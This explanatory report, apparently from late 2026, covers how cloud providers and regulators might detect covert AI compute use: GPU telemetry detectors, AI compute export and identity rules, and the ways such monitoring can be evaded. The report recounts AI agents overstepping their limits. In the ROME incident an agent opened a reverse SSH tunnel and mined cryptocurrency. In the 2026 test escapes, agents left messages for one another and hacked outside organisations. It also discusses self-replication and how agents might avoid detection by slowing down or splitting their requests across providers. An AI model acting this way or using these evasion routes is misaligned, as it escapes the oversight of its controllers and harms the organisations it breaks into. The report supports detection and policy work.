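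A provider also cannot calculate the amount of inference from energy use alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on NVIDIA A100 GPUs varied about 25-fold, mostly because of the chip's number format. Energy use can therefore stay within the range expected of honest work even when it includes hidden work.

In the worst case, an energy meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity. The declared work takes 42% of the time, and hidden work in a simpler number format that runs twice as fast could fill the rest, giving (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16. This is an upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times normal capacity. The strictest extra checks, which include running the declared work again, lower the limit to 0.059, but a cloud provider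 could not easily apply them to every customer.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) comes closest to detecting unusual inference. Kimpson trained a detector only on work a customer would declare, using recordings of the current supplied to one GPU while a small model processed prompts, generated text and was idle. The detector raised an alarm when the current looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 periods of model training hidden among the declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

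When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. The two phases of inference, reading the prompt and writing the answer, are therefore different enough to tell apart. A provider might notice if a machine that normally wrote long answers began reading huge documents. But if the customer had declared both phases, a hacking agent running on the same model would probably look normal, because it also reads and writes text.

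The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

The method adds no work to the GPU, but someone has to record every type of work the customer is allowed to do. With recordings from only one day, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days. Incomplete recordings could also make the detector miss undeclared work. In one test, it missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so its output looked the same as if there had been no hidden training. Kimpson recommends regularly running undeclared work on purpose to check that the detector flags it.

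Training a detector to catch disguises can also make it more likely to mistake ordinary inference for training. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers and tested them on the new recordings. The classifier trained on disguised examples caught every hidden training run in one set of tests, but labelled all prompt reading as training. The one trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of prompt reading, but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

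More detailed measurements might help distinguish types of inference, but they would reveal more about the customer. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how the computation for each token leaves a distinct physical signal that an observer can use to recover information about the text. Readings taken once a second are much coarser. A provider that wants to avoid reading customer data would therefore need to limit the detail of its measurements, as well as its access to prompts and answers.

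Hiding inference may also take less extra compute than hiding training. A training run has to repeat its cycle and update the model, and the tested disguises interfered with that process. A covert user of a trained model could often work more slowly or mix its requests with ordinary ones. This would delay the answers but would not necessarily take more compute. Nobody has measured how much extra compute hiding inference would take.

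For now, the most practical sign of unusual inference on rented chips is probably a change in how busy they are. If a server with eight GPUs is normally idle at night and suddenly runs at full power, the provider can see the change in readings it already collects. It could then ask the customer about the change without knowing what the model was doing. This method would miss covert use that began on the first day, because that use would be part of the baseline.

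## Would an AI agent taking compute without permission be noticed?

The two best-documented cases of AI agents going beyond their permitted computing environment were noticed because security tools flagged unusual network traffic and credential use, not because the agents used a lot of compute. Staff then had to work out that an AI agent was responsible. Both cases happened inside companies that were training or testing the models, and these companies had far more detailed records than a cloud provider normally has of a customer's agent.

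### The ROME incident

Alibaba researchers trained the model ROME to work as an agent, mainly on software tasks. They describe the incident in their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME practised in sandboxes on Alibaba Cloud servers, where it could use software tools and run code.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security rule violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

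The alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the servers' telemetry and the training records of what the agent did in each attempt at a task. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands that led to it.

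In one case, the agent opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This is a connection that starts inside a network and lets someone outside send commands back through it, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the developers, neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

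The developers stress that their first warning came from security monitoring rather than from the training curves, which track how well a model is learning. They mention no alarm based on GPU use. Training GPUs are supposed to be busy, so a simple measure of activity might have shown nothing unusual. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which can distinguish mining from training, might have detected the change. The developers give no figures for the GPU time they lost or how long the mining went on before the first alert.

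Mining was relatively easy to recognise from network traffic, as in the AWS campaign. If the agent had instead run a language model on the same GPUs, without probing the network or opening a tunnel, the firewall might have had nothing to flag.

The developers could not identify the agent from the firewall alerts alone. They also needed their own training records, and a cloud provider would not normally have such records for a customer. The provider could tell the customer that a server was sending suspicious traffic, but the customer would have to find the cause.

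The developers later searched all their logs for similar behaviour. They also built practice tasks with hidden security traps and trained the model on examples of completing such tasks safely.

### Doubts about what the agent was doing

The incident became widely known through a forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*. According to the post, the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task, but commenters pointed out that the technical report contains no such explanation. The report calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training without defining the word, which could mean that the agent was gathering resources for a goal or only that the mining was a by-product of its tool use. The post also says that employees noticed odd resource-use figures, whereas the developers say that the firewall alerted them.

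Commenters disagreed about who was responsible. An employee might have been mining, or an outsider might have planted instructions in something the agent read. The traffic matched the agent's logged commands, which makes a separate intruder less likely, but the two would also match if the agent had been following planted instructions. Readers disagreed about whether to trust the developers to have spotted such instructions in the logs, and they cannot check because the developers quote none of the logs.

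It is also unclear which model was acting. The technical report mentions reinforcement learning, which suggests the model was ROME itself. But the passage appears in a section on preparing training data, and some of that data came from other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude, so one of them may have been the agent.

One commenter quoted a follow-up post on X, apparently from Alibaba, that offers a more ordinary explanation. According to the post, a model told to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to study. That could explain the mining traffic but not the tunnel. Another commenter reported that an AI-text detector had classified the passage about the incident as machine-written. Even if the detector was right, the incident could still have happened, since people can use AI to write up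 real events.

These doubts matter for predicting how often agents will take resources for their own purposes, but less for detection, since the firewall would have flagged the same traffic whatever the reason for it.

### How the 2026 test escapes came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report, OpenAI gives the dates of the alarms and of its responses.

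The first alarm came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find services it can reach. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Agents had been posting such messages since May 12. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of the activity around May 26, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July.

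Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents made the package server unavailable. The outage set off an alarm, the only one OpenAI describes that resulted from heavy use. A second alarm followed on July 5, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separated important signals from routine activity in the company's security records, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

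OpenAI's third alarm came on July 19, almost a week after the agents' last recorded activity at Hugging Face. Unusual requests to systems that manage identities and access triggered it, though those requests had played no part in the break-in. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. In responding to its own incident, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and seen the name of OpenAI's package server. These links led the two companies to realise on July 20 that they were probably investigating the same event.

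In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used "a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way onto the internet. OpenAI ran the models itself, so it could count every token, but token use triggered none of the alarms it describes. Heavy use was normal for this test because OpenAI had deliberately let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

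Reading the agents' reasoning might have worked better. OpenAI says its current monitor, which checks models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Security and research staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

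### An agent that depends on a commercial model

An agent that had escaped would no longer be on its developer's network, so outsiders would have to look for other traces. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Bollinger and colleagues examined what those traces might be. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). Four of the interviews dealt with computing infrastructure.

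Bollinger and colleagues base their main argument on the size of the strongest models. A cybersecurity director told them that running such a model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for some designs. Few companies run models this large for the public. An agent that relies on one of these models can run its own program on a cheap laptop, but it has to send a request to a provider for every step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues call this concentration of computing in a few companies the "inference chokepoint".

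Each request leaves a trace with the provider and on the network that the agent's program uses. The provider records the account and the tokens, and someone has to pay the bill, which the researchers estimate at about $75 a day for a highly active agent. An observer on the network can see a connection to a known provider's address, even though encryption hides the text.

How much an outsider can see depends on how the agent is set up.

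| Set-up | What an outside observer can see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the agent in its own cloud environment and calls a commercial model | Almost nothing, unless the company exposes its records by mistake | The company and the model provider |
| A software vendor builds the agent into its product | The vendor's general security record | The vendor, across all its customers |
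| The agent's program runs on a local machine and calls a commercial model | Connections to the model provider's addresses | The machine's owner and the model provider |
| The program and the model both run on a local machine | Close to nothing | The machine's operator |

The chokepoint is therefore most useful to outsiders in the third case. Even then, the destination of the traffic probably reveals more than its volume. At about four bytes per token, 5 million output tokens a day are only 20 megabytes of text, although the text the agent sends to the model may add much more.

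The cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Bollinger and colleagues made this one of their main findings, but it was one person's judgement, and nobody in the study tested it. The researchers rated this trace as highly valuable but only moderately feasible to monitor.

An AI agent might not pay for its compute. It could misuse compute it already had, as the ROME agent apparently did, or use a stolen key, as human thieves do. If it used a stolen key, the victim's records might not show whether the thief was a person or a program.

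### Telling an agent from ordinary automation

Several of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could identify a rogue agent from its traffic. So many legitimate programs now contact AI providers that traffic volume is not a reliable signal, and only an unusual scale or timing would stand out. A security engineer described years of attempts to automatically flag abnormal behaviour on servers and in browsers. "We never really succeeded at that," the engineer said. Hand-written rules for known threats had worked better.

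Rules for detecting rogue agents are hard to write because there are few known cases to base them on. Interviewees suggested some possible signs. Agents may favour certain domain names or cloud providers, and one expert mentioned misplaced emojis in a system's status messages. An agent that breaks into a machine might fix the weakness it used, to keep other intruders out. A coding agent that runs code continuously but saves less of its work may have moved on to something else. This last sign would appear only in the records of the company that runs the agent.

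A software engineer thought it "futile" to try to distinguish agents from people by technical traces, since both increasingly use the same devices and connections. The engineer recommended applying the same security measures to both. On this view, if an account suddenly downloads a company's customer database, the company should investigate whether a person or an agent controls the account. This fits the 2026 cases, where ordinary security tools flagged the activity before anyone knew that AI agents were responsible.

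Connections to an AI provider are more informative if the observer knows what the machine is for. They mean little on a programmer's laptop, but they would be odd on a server that only stores payroll records. The server's owner knows its purpose, but an outside observer usually doesn't.

Bollinger and colleagues give round-the-clock activity a low detection value, partly because an agent can slow down to a human pace.

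They have more confidence in detecting agents by what they produce. Someone might notice that an agent has done far more than its task required, or has used very advanced methods for a trivial purpose. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 183,000 AI transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions. None of these incidents was evidence that an agent was operating independently, and the method depends on a user seeing the behaviour and sharing it.

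Interviewees warned that users check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, and lose track of what it has done. The agent could then use more of its employer's compute without having to hide it.

### Agents that run their own model

An agent that runs a downloaded model on local hardware sends no requests to a model provider and creates no token bill, so it leaves almost no trace visible from outside. Bollinger and colleagues note that the only visible evidence of such an agent may be reports from people who have dealt with it.

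Several interviewees were not very worried about this in the near term. One said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". An interviewee also said the price of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026. Higher hardware prices could push more advanced AI work towards the large clouds, so that more of it passes through a few providers.

These judgements apply to small machines. An agent that had access to a server with at least eight powerful GPUs could run a much stronger downloaded model. If it rented the server, the cloud provider would have its usual account records and telemetry. If it broke into the server, or used a model server that someone had left open to the internet, the owner might notice only a busier machine.

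### Can agents obtain compute and keep running?

This matters more if agents can obtain compute by themselves, and the newest test results suggest that they can do parts of this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) found that language models can break into computers and copy themselves without human help. The experiments included a chain of copies in widely separated places. The researchers expect even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents on purpose.

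What an agent has to copy depends on its model. If the model is free to download, the agent can copy the whole system, but it needs a machine with suitable chips and may have to move a file of hundreds of gigabytes. The owner of the new machine might notice the transfer, although legitimate AI users download files of that size too. If the agent relies on a commercial model, it can copy only the program that calls the model. That program is small, but every copy still needs the provider to run the model.

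It is also much easier for an agent to copy itself once than to survive for months. A review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It compares two studies from 2025 that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that neither showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while overcoming realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and obtaining more compute. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, so the review's conclusion is a poor guide to what current models can do.

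Obtaining compute was already one of the easier steps in AI replication in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o performed well on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of obtaining compute, but less consistently on other tasks needed for replication. The report concluded that AI systems at the time could not combine all the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. OpenAI's agents have since carried out a long series of steps against a real company over several days, but OpenAI supplied their compute throughout, so they never had to find a way to keep themselves running.

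An agent that obtained compute honestly would also need money to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026) considers agents that could earn money and spend it on their own compute, so that they could keep running without any particular user. People have already tried using OpenClaw for trading and freelance work. The paper describes such self-funding agents as a future possibility, because today's agents typically still depend on compute that a human operator provides.

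*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models could start machines at cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but had particular trouble with identity verification. An identity check might therefore stop an agent that tried to rent compute as a new customer, but an agent that used a stolen key or broke into someone else's server would not have to pass one.

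## Which rules make compute providers check their customers?

No US rule in force requires cloud companies to verify the identity of all their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but appears never to have finished it. Since November 19, 2026, a US export control on AI chips has required data centres abroad to find out whether their large customers are based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. China requires its cloud companies to check customers' real names, though for reasons that have little to do with AI.

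### The unfinished US proposal

The American effort began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them for attacks and giving them up before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers of rented compute to verify their foreign customers' identities.

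President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 (Executive Order 14110) added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for hacking. Until the Commerce Department chose its own definition, such a model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

Commerce combined the two duties in a proposal published on January 29, 2024. A provider would have to establish whether each customer was foreign and, if so, collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would keep these records for two years after the account closed and certify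 its procedures to Commerce every year. It would also have to make sure its foreign resellers ran the same checks.

Under the proposal, Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an adequate programme to detect and deter abuse.

The proposal covered rented compute, so the identity checks would apply to a foreign company that rents eight GPUs, whether for training or inference, but apparently not to one that sends requests to a hosted model. The separate reporting duty covered only training. A provider would have 15 days to report a large training run to the Commerce Department, with the customer's identity and an estimate of the number of operations.

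The public could comment until April 29, 2024. Commerce had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and it appears not to have adopted one since. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which are based on the 2021 order. Commerce could still require those checks but currently does not.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a narrower requirement, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train one of the largest models, and to assess whether the customer planned to do so.

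### The Remote Access Security Act

For a long time, export controls did not cover rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers these controls, advised in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shenzhen that needed a licence to buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

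The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control remote access. Remote access means a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, including a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The bill would authorise Commerce to write rules but would not itself require providers to check their customers. Because chips in American data centres are also subject to US jurisdiction, the rules could in principle cover those data centres.

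The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill still needs the Senate's approval, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it, so *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) has a premature headline.

### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule?

On November 16, 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology.

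The rule controls the chip rather than the cloud service. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 countries in the group, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Under BIS's text the data centre itself may be anywhere, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in those countries.

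In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probable. Regulators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out.

Suppose a Singapore company buys 2,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for a data centre in Malaysia. The shipment needs a licence because the rule adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement would not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the US and someone filed the necessary reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

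If the seller knows that 1,000 of the chips will serve a company from Shenzhen, the sale also needs a licence for that use, as it would even if the data centre were in Norway. If the Shenzhen company becomes a customer two years later, the owner or operator of the data centre then needs the licence, even if no chip moves. If the data centre was already serving that company before the rule came out, it has 90 days from November 19 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

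Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that operators cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content. A server assembled abroad is still subject to the rule if it contains a controlled US chip.

The rule also seems not to cover data centers in the United States. An export control applies when an item leaves the country, or when it changes hands or use abroad, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers". When a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the chips stay in the country. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

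### What counts as significant compute?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). For one chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, reach the threshold. The eight-GPU server from earlier sections would provide about 1% of the threshold if its GPUs were H100s.

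TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the threshold depends on how much capacity a customer can use at once, not how much work they do over a year. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/130 of the 10²⁰ in Biden's order.

A customer just below the threshold could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. At 40% of peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about a year to perform 10²⁵. But the customer could still run many copies of a finished model. The cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that running one of the strongest models takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs in many cases, so 760 could run 47 to 95 copies, each answering many requests at a time.

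Capacity is counted at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with five linked sites in different countries would have to add their capacity together. The firm suggests that such providers consider keeping the compute that serves customers from the listed countries separate from their other compute, and that the industry comment on how capacity is added up.

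It is less clear how the threshold would work across unrelated providers. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of three companies with unconnected data centres, each company would see an amount below the threshold. A customer could easily split inference this way, though a large training run would be difficult to split.

There is also some doubt about whether an operator should add up capacity for each customer separately or across customers. BIS's introduction describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes compute supplied to "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by almost a third.

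### What must a data centre check and record?

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to check whether people or businesses in Macau or the Group D:5 countries own or control the customer, directly or through other companies. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the summary does not list the information an operator has to collect, so operators have to work out for themselves what evidence would be enough.

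A company register may show that a customer is a Singapore firm, but the operator needs to trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. The 2024 proposal used a 25% ownership threshold for this search. BIS's summary mentions "any" ownership or control as something to examine, although the licence requirement itself depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A small Chinese shareholding is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself require a licence.

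The operator also has to consider its resellers' customers. Because indirect access counts, an operator that rents chips to a reseller remains responsible if it knows whom the reseller serves. Some operators have no direct relationship with those customers and would have to obtain the information by contract. They would also need to keep checking after the sale, since a customer may grow past the threshold or come under a new parent company.

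Businesses subject to US export regulations must generally keep records for five years. For a data centre, these could include ownership searches, contracts, the number of chips assigned to each customer and any evidence that a customer qualified for an exemption. Since the licence requirement depends on what a company knew, these records are its main defence if BIS later investigates.

None of this requires the operator to read prompts or inspect the customer's software. Most of the evidence comes from contracts and company registers, and the operator already knows how many chips it has rented out.

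BIS had already made customer checks a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, requires the business that receives the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users. The company responsible for the checks may itself be Chinese, and the US government has limited means of confirming that it carries them out.

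### Does the rule cover inference?

The rule covers inference on rented chips, although parts of BIS's explanation mention only training. In the summary, BIS says the rule aims to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. Later, BIS refers to computing power that customers can use for the "training or running" of such models, and lists cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

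Whether a licence is needed depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia is over the threshold whether it uses them to train a model or only to answer its users' questions.

This is a change from earlier US measures, which mostly dealt with training. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It restricted chip exports worldwide and controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), it also gave providers of rented compute a new "red flag" concerning the training of advanced models, a warning sign they would have to investigate. In May 2025 BIS announced that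 it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of it.

Ansari's finding that US compute thresholds impose no duties on inference is therefore out of date for export controls. The EU's threshold for large models still imposes no duties on inference.

Access to a hosted model is a less certain case. A Chinese company that buys tokens does not rent chips, but the provider runs chips to answer its requests. BIS's wording, "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company, could cover this. BIS's opening explanation does not settle the point or give a way to convert tokens into TPP.

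Even if tokens count, few customers would buy enough to reach the threshold. Suppose 760 H100s ran a model with 100 billion active parameters at a tenth of their peak speed, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training. By the earlier formula for compute, they would process about 32 billion tokens a day. The highly active agent in Bollinger and colleagues' estimate produces 5 million, so using that capacity would take about 6,500 such agents. The rule targets companies that rent whole sections of a data centre, and a single covert user would fall far below its threshold.

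One exemption does depend on what the chips are used for. The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because BIS does not regard them as the same kind of threat. These systems can use many chips, so the exemption could matter a great deal to China's big internet companies. But an operator may have little evidence beyond the customer's own statement that the chips are running a recommender. The telemetry experiments mostly separated training from inference, and none tested whether a provider could tell a recommender from a language model.

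### First criticisms

One early objection is that BIS did not write the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and written its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS employs the specialists in export law and chips, and it will have to interpret and enforce the text.

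Businesses also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, because it is an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy institute, which says that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies. Commerce relied on its powers under the 2018 act. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

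The sharpest legal dispute may be over past conduct. For years BIS's published position was that cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and many data centres served Chinese customers on that basis. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether such arrangements were lawful. Chips sent to a company headquartered in China needed a licence even outside China, and in guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for such licences. The same guidance let genuine data-centre operators continue, until further notice, to use chips they already had. A company that relied on these statements now has reason to challenge any suggestion that it broke the law.

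Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would therefore still be useful if Congress passed it. It would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, so BIS would no longer have to treat a new cloud customer as a change in a chip's use.

Enforcement will depend partly on other governments, because many of the data centres and company records are outside the US. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls. American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson reports that some of the chips it bought may have gone to China. The rule is too new for licence decisions or penalties to show how well the checks work.

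### The EU, the UK and China

The EU's AI Act does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. Its duties for large models fall on the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can rebut this. That total excludes running the finished model but includes inference used to generate synthetic training data for it before release.

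The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The EU's sanctions on Russia are closer to the American rule. In October 2025 the EU banned the supply of certain AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. The ban includes access to models and platforms for training, fine-tuning and inference. It has no compute threshold, so European providers have to screen even small customers well enough to avoid supplying a banned one.

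The UK has no comparable law on identifying compute customers. Its network-security regulations require cloud providers to protect their services and report incidents, and a bill introduced in November 2025 would extend similar duties to data centres. These measures protect the infrastructure from attackers but do not cover how paying customers use it.

China has the most direct identity requirement of the three. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that offer cloud services or server hosting to obtain customers' real identities when signing an agreement. A provider may not serve someone who refuses. If a provider's monitoring flags an account as abnormal and possibly fraudulent, the provider must verify the account again and may need to restrict or suspend it.

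The Chinese law therefore links unusual use to a new identity check, which the November US rule does not do. But the abnormal activity the Chinese law covers is fraud. It sets no threshold for AI compute, and a customer who has given a real name can run any amount of inference without triggering a special report under this law.

### Which thresholds apply to training and inference?

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

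| Measure | Status | Who has the duty | Threshold | Does it cover inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal (2024) | Proposed, apparently never adopted | US providers of rented compute and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks; large training runs for reports | Identity checks would, on rented compute; reports would not |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Operators of large clusters | Enough compute to train one of the largest models | No |
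| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Never enforced, now rescinded | Mainly exporters | 10²⁶ training operations for model weights | Not under the weights threshold |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Depends on later rules | None in the bill | Could, if Commerce chose |
| BIS remote-access rule (2026) | In force | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | 12,000,000 TPP | Yes, on rented chips; unclear for hosted models |
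| EU AI Act | In force | Model developers | 10²⁵ training operations | Only when it produces training data |
| EU sanctions on Russia | In force | Companies bound by EU law | None | Yes |
| China's anti-fraud law | In force | Cloud and hosting companies in China | None | Yes, because all cloud customers must identify themselves |

None of these thresholds measures how much inference a customer uses over time. The EU counts the operations in a training run, which may last months, while BIS measures the speed of the chips available to a customer. A company from a listed country could run inference on 700 H100s all year and stay below the BIS threshold, but the data centre would need a licence if the company had access to 800 for a week.

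## What can identity checks and usage monitoring achieve together?

Identity checks don't catch a thief using a stolen key, and usage monitoring can flag a business that is only growing, so several researchers have proposed combining the two. Their designs work well for the few customers who rent thousands of chips, but less well for the far larger number who send requests to a hosted model.

### Three designs

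*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on customers who use about as much compute as it takes to train a leading model. In 2023 that meant models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers would verify each customer's company registration, directors and any owners with a stake of at least 25%, and ask what the compute is for. They would report customers who match a government-defined high-risk profile, such as companies on a sanctions list or with unclear funding. They would also confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, partly to stop an AI agent from buying compute for itself.

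To measure use, the provider would convert the chip-hours on its bills into operations:

operations ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed reached

If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a customer using H100s at 40% of their peak speed would reach it after about 7 million chip-hours, since each chip would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to complete its checks, and the provider would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing them.

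Chip-hours are only a rough measure of training. Egan and Heim note that trial runs can raise a developer's total to between two and four times the compute in the final run. They leave inference out of their scheme, but a customer who ran a finished model on 800 H100s for a year would also use 7 million chip-hours. To distinguish this from training, the provider would have to ask the customer or look at other evidence, such as how the chips are networked.

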